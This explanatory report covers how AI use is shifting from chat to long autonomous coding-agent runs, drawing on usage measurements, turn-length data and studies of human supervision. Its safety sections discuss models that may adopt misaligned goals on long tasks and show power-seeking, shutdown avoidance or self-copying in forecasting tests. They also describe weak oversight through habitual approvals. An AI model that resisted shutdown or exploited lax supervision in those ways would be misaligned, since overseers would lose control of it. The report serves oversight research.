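# How fast AI use is shifting from chat to long autonomous agent runs: usage data and projections

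## What is an autonomous agent workload, and why does it matter how common it is?

An autonomous agent workload is the part of AI use in which a language model works through a task on its own, taking many steps with software tools before a person next intervenes. Language models are programs that produce text in response to text, and most people know them from chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer one message at a time. AI companies now also sell agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop to pursue a task, for example by running code or sending messages. Two well-known examples are OpenAI's Codex, first released in April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code, both of which began as tools for programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts chats, which are often short and self-contained, with agents, which can operate independently for minutes or hours.

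The share of AI use that has already moved from chats to agents matters for planning computing capacity and office work. It also matters for AI safety, because some failures that worry researchers may occur only in long, loosely supervised work.

### One problem, handled by a chatbot and by an agent

Suppose the automatic tests for a website's login code are failing. A programmer using a chatbot pastes in the error message and asks what is wrong. The software splits this text into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model reads these input tokens and produces output tokens one at a time, and the software turns the output back into words. The programmer reads the explanation, opens the file and changes the code by hand.

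Anthropic describes the agent's version of this case in its developer documentation. The programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a certain file. The model first makes a tool call (one action an agent takes through a tool), in this case a command to run the tests. The program around the model executes the command and returns the result, which shows three failures. The model then makes two more tool calls to read the login code and its tests. Next it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The model then writes its first message to the programmer, and the work stops. One human message has led to five tool calls and four passes through the model.

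An agent run has no fixed number of calls. Codex, for example, keeps executing tool calls and querying the model again until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). That can take hundreds of calls.

A model's context is everything it has to work from when it produces its next output: instructions, earlier messages, files and tool results. Codex resends the whole context on every pass, and each result makes it longer, so the total text sent grows with the square of the number of passes. If every pass adds 1,000 tokens, the model takes in about 5 million input tokens over 100 passes, although the context never exceeds 100,000. Bolin explains that providers avoid most of the repeated computation by storing their work on the unchanged beginning of the text. When a run approaches the maximum context length, the software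 replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

A turn is all the work done from a human message until the model stops. The chatbot's single answer is one turn, and so is the entire repair of the login code. This report follows Bolin's usage, but Anthropic's developer documentation uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop. A session is a series of turns in one conversation or piece of work. An autonomous run is a turn, or a chain of automatically started turns, in which an agent takes many steps without human input.

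Such chains are easy to set up. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, explains how a user can define when a task is done. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks that condition and, if it isn't met, sends the agent back to work, until the agent meets the goal or reaches a limit. The user can also set a prompt to run on a timer. In one of the guide's examples, Claude Code checks for new bug reports every hour, fixes what it finds and responds to each report, with no person present when the work begins.

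### A matter of degree

No agreed definition separates a chatbot that searches the web once before answering from an agent that spends the night rewriting a company's software. Both use tools, so a definition based on tool use alone puts them in the same class. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, because a company can observe tool calls. It treats autonomy as a separate matter of degree, which depends on the model, how closely the user supervises it and the design of the product.

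A product's label is not enough to tell whether a workload is agentic. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in OpenAI's agent, Codex, used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of turns in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The paper adds that tool use is an imperfect sign of agency, since some simple conversations include tool calls and some agentic work needs few of them.

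Agent use can be counted in users, sessions, requests, tokens, or hours of running time, and how common agents are depends heavily on the choice. Someone who types one instruction in the evening and leaves an agent working until morning is one user with one request, but accounts for many hours and perhaps millions of tokens. In the OpenAI data, the share of users who use agents is very different from agents' share of tokens. Companies also can't measure every unit equally well. Many agents reach a model through its API, the programming interface that companies use to build their own products on the model, and Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session.

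### Why the frequency matters for safety

Companies test a model before they release it, but a test can reveal only what happens in the situations it includes. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a model that generally behaves well might still adopt misaligned goals, meaning aims that its developers and users did not intend, in certain contexts. For example, a model might occasionally become misaligned when someone gives it a particularly ambitious real-world task. If such tasks are rare, the tests may contain none. Redwood adds that the misalignment could then spread through channels of communication, and points to the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. That episode is evidence that an odd trait can spread during deployment, but not that ambitious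 tasks produce ambitious goals, which remains a hypothesis.

The hypothesis that goal-directed misbehavior depends on long agent runs has some logic behind it. A chat answer leaves a model little room to pursue a goal, because the text ends and a person decides what to do with it. An agent on a long task has to keep pursuing a goal through obstacles, and it has the means to act. If goal-directed misbehavior needs those conditions, how often it can occur depends on the number of runs that meet them, and hardly at all on the total number of messages people send to AI models.

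The arithmetic is simple. If there are N occasions on which a failure could happen, and it happens on each with probability p, the expected number of failures is

N × p.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the case of a model that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful output once in a million queries. The average is one harmful output a day. That does not make one certain on any given day. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which here comes to about 63%. (Their footnote treats the two quantities as equal, an approximation that works only when N × p is well below one.)

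Now suppose the failure in this example happens only in overnight autonomous runs, which make up 1,000 of the million daily requests, and that one in a thousand of these runs fails. The average is still one failure a day, but a test set of only chat questions would never reveal it, however large the set. If overnight runs grow to 100,000 of the million daily requests and the model stays the same, the average rises to 100 failures a day.

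The probability p can change as N grows, because new users bring different tasks and developers fix the failures they find. The formula also gives every failure the same weight, whether it is an offensive sentence or a deleted database. Using it also requires deciding what counts as one occasion. A run with 300 tool calls contains 300 chances to take a bad action, so a failure rate per run is not directly comparable to a failure rate per chat answer. Still, estimating the expected number of failures tied to long runs requires an estimate of how many long runs there are.

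### Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

The other factor, p, is hard to measure when it is small. After a thousand tests without a failure, a developer still cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 350 with 95% confidence, and a widely used model may process billions of queries a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. They call the probability that a query produces the behavior in question its elicitation probability. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query that looks safe can still have a measurable chance of producing the behavior. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation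 probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than those in a small test.

Their method therefore tracks how bad the worst queries get as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000) is then roughly the highest probability to expect among a thousand queries. Jones and colleagues found that −log(−log Q(n)) rises roughly in a straight line with log n, as extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test set and extend it to larger n.

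In a hypothetical example, the worst query in 100 produces the behavior with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, which gives about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and inferring how cold it is further down.

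Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Their forecasts underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence.

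Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the worry about agents. They gave a model up to 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and had it answer two-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler forecasting model. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, on questions where the tests had not yet shown the model preferring the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that picking an option on a synthetic quiz may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

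Jones and colleagues list other limits. Their forecasts rest on ten data points, so they vary with the particular test set. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but going from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating twice as far, on a logarithmic scale, as they could check. Most of their misuse experiments also tracked the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. Angell and colleagues later removed the need for that stand-in. They steer a model into an unsafe version of itself, sample harmful answers from it, and reweight the results to recover the original model's probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that p can change sharply with wording. For one harmful request, a harmless-looking rewording raised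 Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to about one in five. They tested only single questions, without tools or long runs.

For the move from chat to agents, the most important assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not their kind. A shift toward long autonomous runs changes the kind, so a line fitted to chat questions can't be assumed to hold for those runs. The researchers suggest updating the forecasts continuously on live traffic, which would help only to the extent that a company can see what its agents are doing.

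Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI try to bring the tests closer to real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take past conversations, have an unreleased model write the next response, and count the misbehavior. Across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, the predicted rates generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The method can still miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Agent runs are harder to replay than chats because they can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files and services at the time, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm being studied. In a trial on roughly 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, another model simulated the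 tool results. When it had enough access to the original code and records, an AI judge could barely distinguish its simulations from real runs. Williams and colleagues caution that replaying older conversations may not reveal failures that depend on new abilities.

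## How can AI use be measured without reading people's conversations?

AI companies have records of how people use their models, but these include medical worries, business plans and other things users would not want an analyst to see. There are also millions of messages a day, too many for people to read. The companies therefore have a language model read the conversations, and their researchers see only totals and short descriptions of groups of conversations. The numbers depend on how well the model sorts the conversations and on which ones the company leaves out.

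### From a conversation to a cluster

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study how people use its model, Claude. The system takes a random sample of conversations and extracts attributes, called facets, from each one, such as the language, the number of turns or the user's task. Ordinary software can count the turns, while a model writes a short summary of the task and is instructed to leave out anything private.

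One of the paper's examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of chats. A user asked how to make a father character in a modified version of the game Minecraft, and the model summarized this as a request for help creating such a character. Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means groups similar embeddings into clusters, of which there can be many thousands. The Minecraft question went into a cluster about video game development. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster, writes a title and description for each cluster, and arranges the clusters under broader headings.

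Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. A model also removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private details, and analysts see the remaining clusters. In a check on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

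That is evidence of privacy, but not proof. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich written descriptions. One such guarantee, differential privacy, puts a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about any one person. In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy research blog, Ted was mildly surprised that Anthropic had not used a method with provable privacy. The post introduces *CLIOPATRA*, which is about extracting private information from this kind of system.

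### How accurate the labels are

Tamkin and colleagues first tested Clio's stages separately. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also checked 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. To test the whole system, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It got 84% right on a second artificial set, which covered subjects such as illegal drug manufacture. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material.

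These results are good for identifying what people talk about, but they apply less well to agents. The summaries failed mainly on long conversations with several topics, where they left out some of the user's requests, and long agent sessions can easily cover several topics too. The tests also covered only topics, whereas a study of agents may use a model to rate how independently an agent acted.

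Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and now applies it to Claude Code as well as chats, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). A researcher writes a set of questions, and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. The tool then clusters the open-ended answers and tallies the multiple-choice and numerical ones.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the method's limits. The 2024 accuracy figures do not support judgments about a model's behavior or a user's emotions, because nobody had validated such questions. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common something is, and multiple-choice questions are better. If a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find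 one, however small. Such a question could therefore make misbehavior by agents look far more common than it is.

### OpenAI's classifiers and a router's logs

For OpenAI's study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues drew up a list of task types in advance, such as bug fixing and data queries, and had a model assign each request to one of them. This meant the researchers did not need to read the messages. OpenAI had already used automated tools to sort chats this way in *How people are using ChatGPT*. The HBS AI Institute puts that study's sample at about 1.1 million conversations, from which the researchers had first removed personal details.

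Fixed categories make it easy to compare months or groups of users. But a use nobody anticipated ends up under "other" or in the wrong category. Anthropic designed Clio partly to find uses that its analysts had not thought to look for.

In the Codex study, Johnston and colleagues used 3% of users to track which kinds of people were adopting Codex, and 4% to compare the tasks of individual and organizational users. To estimate how long the requested tasks would take a skilled person, they used 0.1% of individual accounts, and only accounts whose owners let OpenAI train models on their data. That restriction matters more than the sample's small size, because it excludes organizational accounts. People who share their data may also use agents differently from people who refuse.

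The researchers checked one classifier, which separates software developers from other users, against the job titles of a small sample of employees. It labeled more than 90% of the engineers as developers and more than 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. But engineers and salespeople are easy to tell apart, so this is weak evidence of its accuracy on less clear-cut jobs.

Routers, which are services that pass developers' requests on to models from many companies, avoid most of these classification problems by recording less. Their logs record which model received a request, how many tokens went in and out, and whether the model called a tool, but mostly leave out the text. Researchers can use this metadata to compare competing models on the same measures. It can't show whether a person was waiting for the answer, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

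### Runs and uses missing from the data

An AI company sees only its own traffic, so a programmer who asks ChatGPT questions and uses Claude Code for coding appears in OpenAI's data as someone who only chats.

Because Anthropic cannot link API requests into sessions, its study of agent autonomy sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from the API. An agent that makes 300 calls to finish a job counts 300 times as much as one that makes a single call, so the results describe agents' overall activity rather than a typical agent's behavior. Anthropic also cannot tell whether a person later reviews the work in the customer's own software, or whether an alarming action was real or part of a security test.

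Minimum cluster sizes hide the rarest uses. If only two customers had agents doing a certain dangerous job, that job would not appear as a cluster in Anthropic's published results. Anthropic's safety staff run the tool without the minimums and can trace results to accounts, but only a few authorized people see those results.

Before releasing a set of clusters in 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in the cluster's description. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will protect people better but also hide more of the unusual uses.

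Software can measure some quantities without clusters. For instance, Anthropic can report how long the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasts without describing what the agent was doing. These figures have a different gap, because Anthropic's run lengths cover only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those in a batch script, from their running times. Both therefore miss runs that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard, which are among the most autonomous kinds of AI use.

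OpenAI's measure also leaves out gaps of more than 30 minutes between responses, because they often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for its user. This would also exclude the time an agent spends waiting two hours for a long calculation. The published lengths are not necessarily too short overall, since many scripted runs may last only seconds. But a count of unattended runs based on these data would be too low.

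### An error that goes one way

Classifier mistakes can skew a measurement in one direction. Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each sampled API tool call, and Claude found some form of human involvement in 73% of them. A manual check found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Many transcripts contain the words of a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a user whose comments the agent is moderating.

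Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude made this mistake on a third of the calls with no human involvement, and never made the opposite mistake. If h is the true share of calls with a person involved, the reported share is

h + (1 − h)/3 = 0.73,

which gives h ≈ 0.60. Calls with nobody involved would then make up about 40% of the total instead of the apparent 27%. A larger sample would not help, because the same mistake would recur in it.

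Anthropic treats its estimate as an upper bound on human involvement. Its researchers could check Claude's labels against internal data in some cases, but they couldn't inspect the customer data behind the published figure because of privacy rules, so the error rate on that data could be different.

### Companies studying their own products

The Codex study has only OpenAI-affiliated authors, including two paid contractors, and OpenAI sells Codex. Anthropic also sells the agents it studies. Both companies benefit from figures that show rapid adoption, and Anthropic, which presents itself as careful about safety, also benefits from figures that show people supervising their agents.

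Selective reporting is a bigger worry than invented numbers. The company decides which questions to ask, which measure to put first and whether to publish. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis with another definition because the conversations are private. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to withhold usage data even when publishing it would serve the public. Still, Anthropic disclosed that its classifier overcounts human involvement, and its willingness to report a flaw that weakens one of its own reassuring findings is some evidence of good faith.

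In spring 2026 Anthropic tried a partial remedy by letting three outside groups design their own studies, each using roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University studied how people divide work with Claude. It found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, and that in nearly three-quarters the person set the direction while Claude assisted. The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford studied how people's feelings relate to Claude's behavior. In its early results, warmth from Claude was associated with more positive users, and refusals or disagreement with users pushing back. Both studies rely on Claude's judgments about matters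 the 2024 tests did not cover, so the Stanford percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much time coding agents save by having Claude guess how long each task would have taken without AI and comparing that with the time the work actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's guesses correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. This gives the estimates some support from outside the conversations, but the guesses could still be consistently too high.

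The outside groups chose the questions, but Anthropic collected the data. Anthropic says it picked groups it already had a relationship with, ran the tool on its own servers and paid for the runs. Its staff reviewed every cluster before handing over the results. In each study, they edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters because those clusters described ways around Claude's safeguards. They also dropped one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. The agreements limited Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the groups free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic has released the outputs the groups received, so other researchers can check the groups' conclusions, but not whether Claude interpreted the conversations correctly.

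The groups had little chance to refine their questions on Claude conversations. They practiced on WildChat, where use is more casual, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. None of the three groups set out to count long autonomous runs. METR's sample came from individual Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it could not cover the agents that businesses build through the API.

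## How long do coding agents work alone, and how closely do people supervise them?

Most turns in Claude Code end within a minute. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns each lasted more than about 45 minutes, up from a cutoff of under 25 minutes three months earlier. These figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which followed interactive Claude Code sessions from start to finish. Nearly all the work in those sessions was programming. The study also examined individual tool calls from Anthropic's API traffic, but those calls don't show how long an agent worked alone.

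### Short turns and a few very long ones

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable too.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes when the study appeared. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from their holidays may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work.

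Few sessions contain even one turn of that length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that a typical session has about four turns. If the longest turns were spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 would contain one. They probably cluster among a few heavy users, so the true share is likely smaller.

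The same study found that each prompt set off about ten actions by Claude on average, such as reading a file or running a command. As with turn lengths, a small group of sessions was far above the typical level. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

### Why turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy

Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for how independently an agent works, because other factors also affect it. A faster model finishes the same job sooner. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that writes output 2.5 times as quickly as the standard version, so a 40-minute turn spent entirely on writing output would shrink to 16 minutes. An agent can also shorten a turn by giving parts of the job to subagents, which are other agents that can work at the same time. *SWE-chat* (2026), a Stanford University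 study of coding sessions by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, found that Claude Code handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions.

Harder tasks lengthen turns, and so does waiting. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code records by Jellyfish Research, a company that links such records to GitHub activity, describes two agents whose waiting would count as long autonomous turns. One ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. The other woke every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output.

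An influx of new users can also lower the share of long turns. Suppose that two in every thousand turns by experienced users last more than 45 minutes, and that no turn by a new user does. If new users go from producing none of the turns to producing half of them, the overall rate falls from two in a thousand to one, even though nobody has changed how they work. Anthropic's percentiles show the combined effect of all these factors, and the study could not separate them.

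Session length is a poor measure of how long coding agents work alone, because it includes time spent waiting for the person. In SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of recorded Claude and Codex sessions, the average session lasts 7.5 hours, but 6.8 of those hours fall between the agent's answer and the person's next message. Session length therefore overstates the agent's working time about tenfold.

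### Did the longest turns keep getting longer?

Between the start of October and early January, the 99.9th percentile grew about 1.8-fold. At that pace, it would have reached about three hours by September 2026. Two outside sources cover parts of that period, and neither shows growth on that scale.

Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. From January to September 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile for the whole period was 55 minutes. The median stayed fairly steady from month to month, while the length of the longest turns fluctuated.

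The fluctuation is unsurprising because there are so few long turns. The dataset has about 229,000 prompts, and if Claude Code's share of prompts matches its share of sessions, only about 160 Claude Code turns are above the 99.9th percentile. That is four or five in a typical week, so one developer with an unusual project could change the weekly figure a lot. The developers are also early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes it. The dataset is a useful check from outside Anthropic, but it is too small to show whether the longest turns are getting longer or shorter.

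The dataset's averages suggest that a small share of long turns accounts for most of the time agents spend running. Nine in ten Claude Code turns lasted less than a minute and a half, but across all the agents in the dataset, turns averaged 3.5 minutes when the prompt was about understanding or testing code and 6.3 minutes when it asked for code to be written. If nine in ten of the understanding and testing turns were also under a minute and a half, they would contribute at most 1.35 minutes to the 3.5-minute average, and the longest tenth would account for at least 60% of the running time.

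Jellyfish Research reports longer turns than Anthropic, with a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes in data from spring 2026. The figure stayed around 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish's numbers are higher partly because it measures turns in whole minutes and adds one to each, so its median of one minute is the shortest length it can record. Its customers are also companies, whose automated tests can keep an agent waiting.

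Neither source continues Anthropic's own series, and the differences between their levels don't show growth. Within each source, the longest turns rose and fell without a sustained increase. The fast increase in late 2025 was real, but the later evidence weighs against projecting it forward at the same rate.

Long runs could also be growing outside interactive use even if the longest interactive turns are not getting longer. Anthropic excluded runs started by a script or another program, which it described as a substantial share of activity. If a developer first tries an overnight job by hand and later schedules it, the long turn drops out of the interactive figures even though the agent still does the same work.

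### Could models handle more autonomy than users give them?

Anthropic concluded that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If Anthropic is right, long autonomous runs could become much more common without new models, simply because people change their habits. Tests of new models would then do little to predict that increase.

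The argument rests partly on comparing Anthropic's 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted only about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, because METR's figure measures how long a person would need and Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran. If an agent did five hours of human work in 42 minutes, there would be no gap between what it can do and how it is used. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask for feedback and people interrupt it.

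Anthropic also points out that the length of the longest turns rose smoothly while it was releasing new models. If model ability alone set the limit, the longest turns should have jumped with each release. This suggests that other factors matter too, but a seven-day average blurs jumps, and users move to a new model over weeks. Jellyfish recorded a surge after the release of Opus 4.7, which suggests that a release can affect the longest turns at least for a while.

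The trend appears in only one turn in a thousand, and the other 999 hardly changed. A few enthusiasts could have produced it, which is a good reason not to say that agents in general work twice as long. This weakens the idea of an overhang less, since most turns would stay short if most users gave their agents little autonomy. But turns would also stay short if most requests were small, such as renaming a variable, and in that case users wouldn't be withholding autonomy.

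Anthropic has some evidence that does not depend on extreme turns. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures do not measure the overhang, which is how much further people could have reduced their interventions.

A more direct test is to remove some supervision and see whether more work gets done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Business-plan customers who used the setting shipped about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Early adopters may have been more productive to begin with, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, this is evidence that waiting for approval slowed at least some work.

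The evidence shows that most use involves tasks far shorter than those models can complete. It does not yet show how much of this gap exists because people limit the agent rather than because they have no long tasks to give it.

### From approving each action to watching the work

At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default, but users could choose to automatically approve every action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In these terms, a user who switches to automatic approval moves from approver toward observer.

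Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as trust building steadily, but adds that some users may only have been changing the default to suit a preference they already had.

Part of the rise could also reflect which users become experienced. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start, so comparing new and experienced users may overstate how much a given person's habits changed.

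Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand and rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

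That is plausible, but measuring interruptions per turn may overstate the case, because a longer turn offers more chances to interrupt. In its later study, Anthropic found that each prompt set off about five actions for novices and about twelve for experts. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, interruptions would fall from about 1 per 100 actions to about 0.75. This is only an illustration, because the two studies measure different things, and a person can be an expert on a task but new to the tool. Still, the rise from 5% to 9% is not enough on its own to conclude that experienced users watch each step as closely.

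People also interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude judged that people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%, and that the user already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%.

People usually seem to stay at or near the keyboard when they use coding agents. In SyFI TraceLab's recordings, the median wait between the end of an agent's answer and the next human message is about 86 seconds, and nine in ten replies arrive within about 15 minutes. The longest gaps run to many hours, so some people leave their agents and come back later.

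People pay more attention to what the agent should do than to how it does it. Anthropic had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in their logs. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the user stepped in when Claude had finished a plan and was about to start on it, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

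### Who stops the work more often, Claude or the user?

An agent can limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask a question. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason Claude stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%) and seeking approval before an action (11%).

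This matters for safety because a person who isn't watching closely depends on the agent to notice when it needs help. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask when it matters, and that product features such as planning mode affect how often it stops.

The Stanford data suggest the opposite. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. They were surprised by how much lower the agent's figure was than in Anthropic's study. The two studies covered different groups of users and may have used different methods. In Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification request, Claude uses a special tool to present a question and a set of options. If they counted only uses of that tool, their figure leaves out questions asked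 at the end of ordinary replies. It is still unclear whether agents or people stop the work more often.

Users correct an agent more often after it finishes than by interrupting it. In the same data, they objected after the agent had finished in roughly 46% of cases, for instance by correcting a misunderstanding or reporting that the new code didn't work. Together with interruptions, this comes to about half of all prompts. A small language model classified the messages, and it agreed with human reviewers on whether a message was an objection in 79% of test cases, so the 46% figure is approximate.

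Users still objected about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. But an objection made after the agent's turn comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, and it covers only the problems the user notices. Per line of code, an automated scanner flagged new security weaknesses about 3.8 times as often in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code as in sessions where people wrote all of it.

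### When approval becomes a habit

When people stop approving each action, the loss of oversight depends on how carefully they had been reading the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives reasons to doubt that they read them closely. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these were probably for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more critically.

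Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, without telling them which behavior it was studying. In each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

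The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so 13.6% may understate how alert people are when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. The stakes were equally low throughout the session, so the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss and looks like people growing used to clicking "yes".

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that agents have more autonomy than their settings indicate if approvals are a formality. The paper recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit proposals, and testing them with harmless proposals that contain deliberate errors. By that standard, the February study's figures on automatic approval are a poor measure of how much human judgment was involved. Some of the beginners who approved every action by hand may have had little more control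 than the experienced users who had turned approval requests off.

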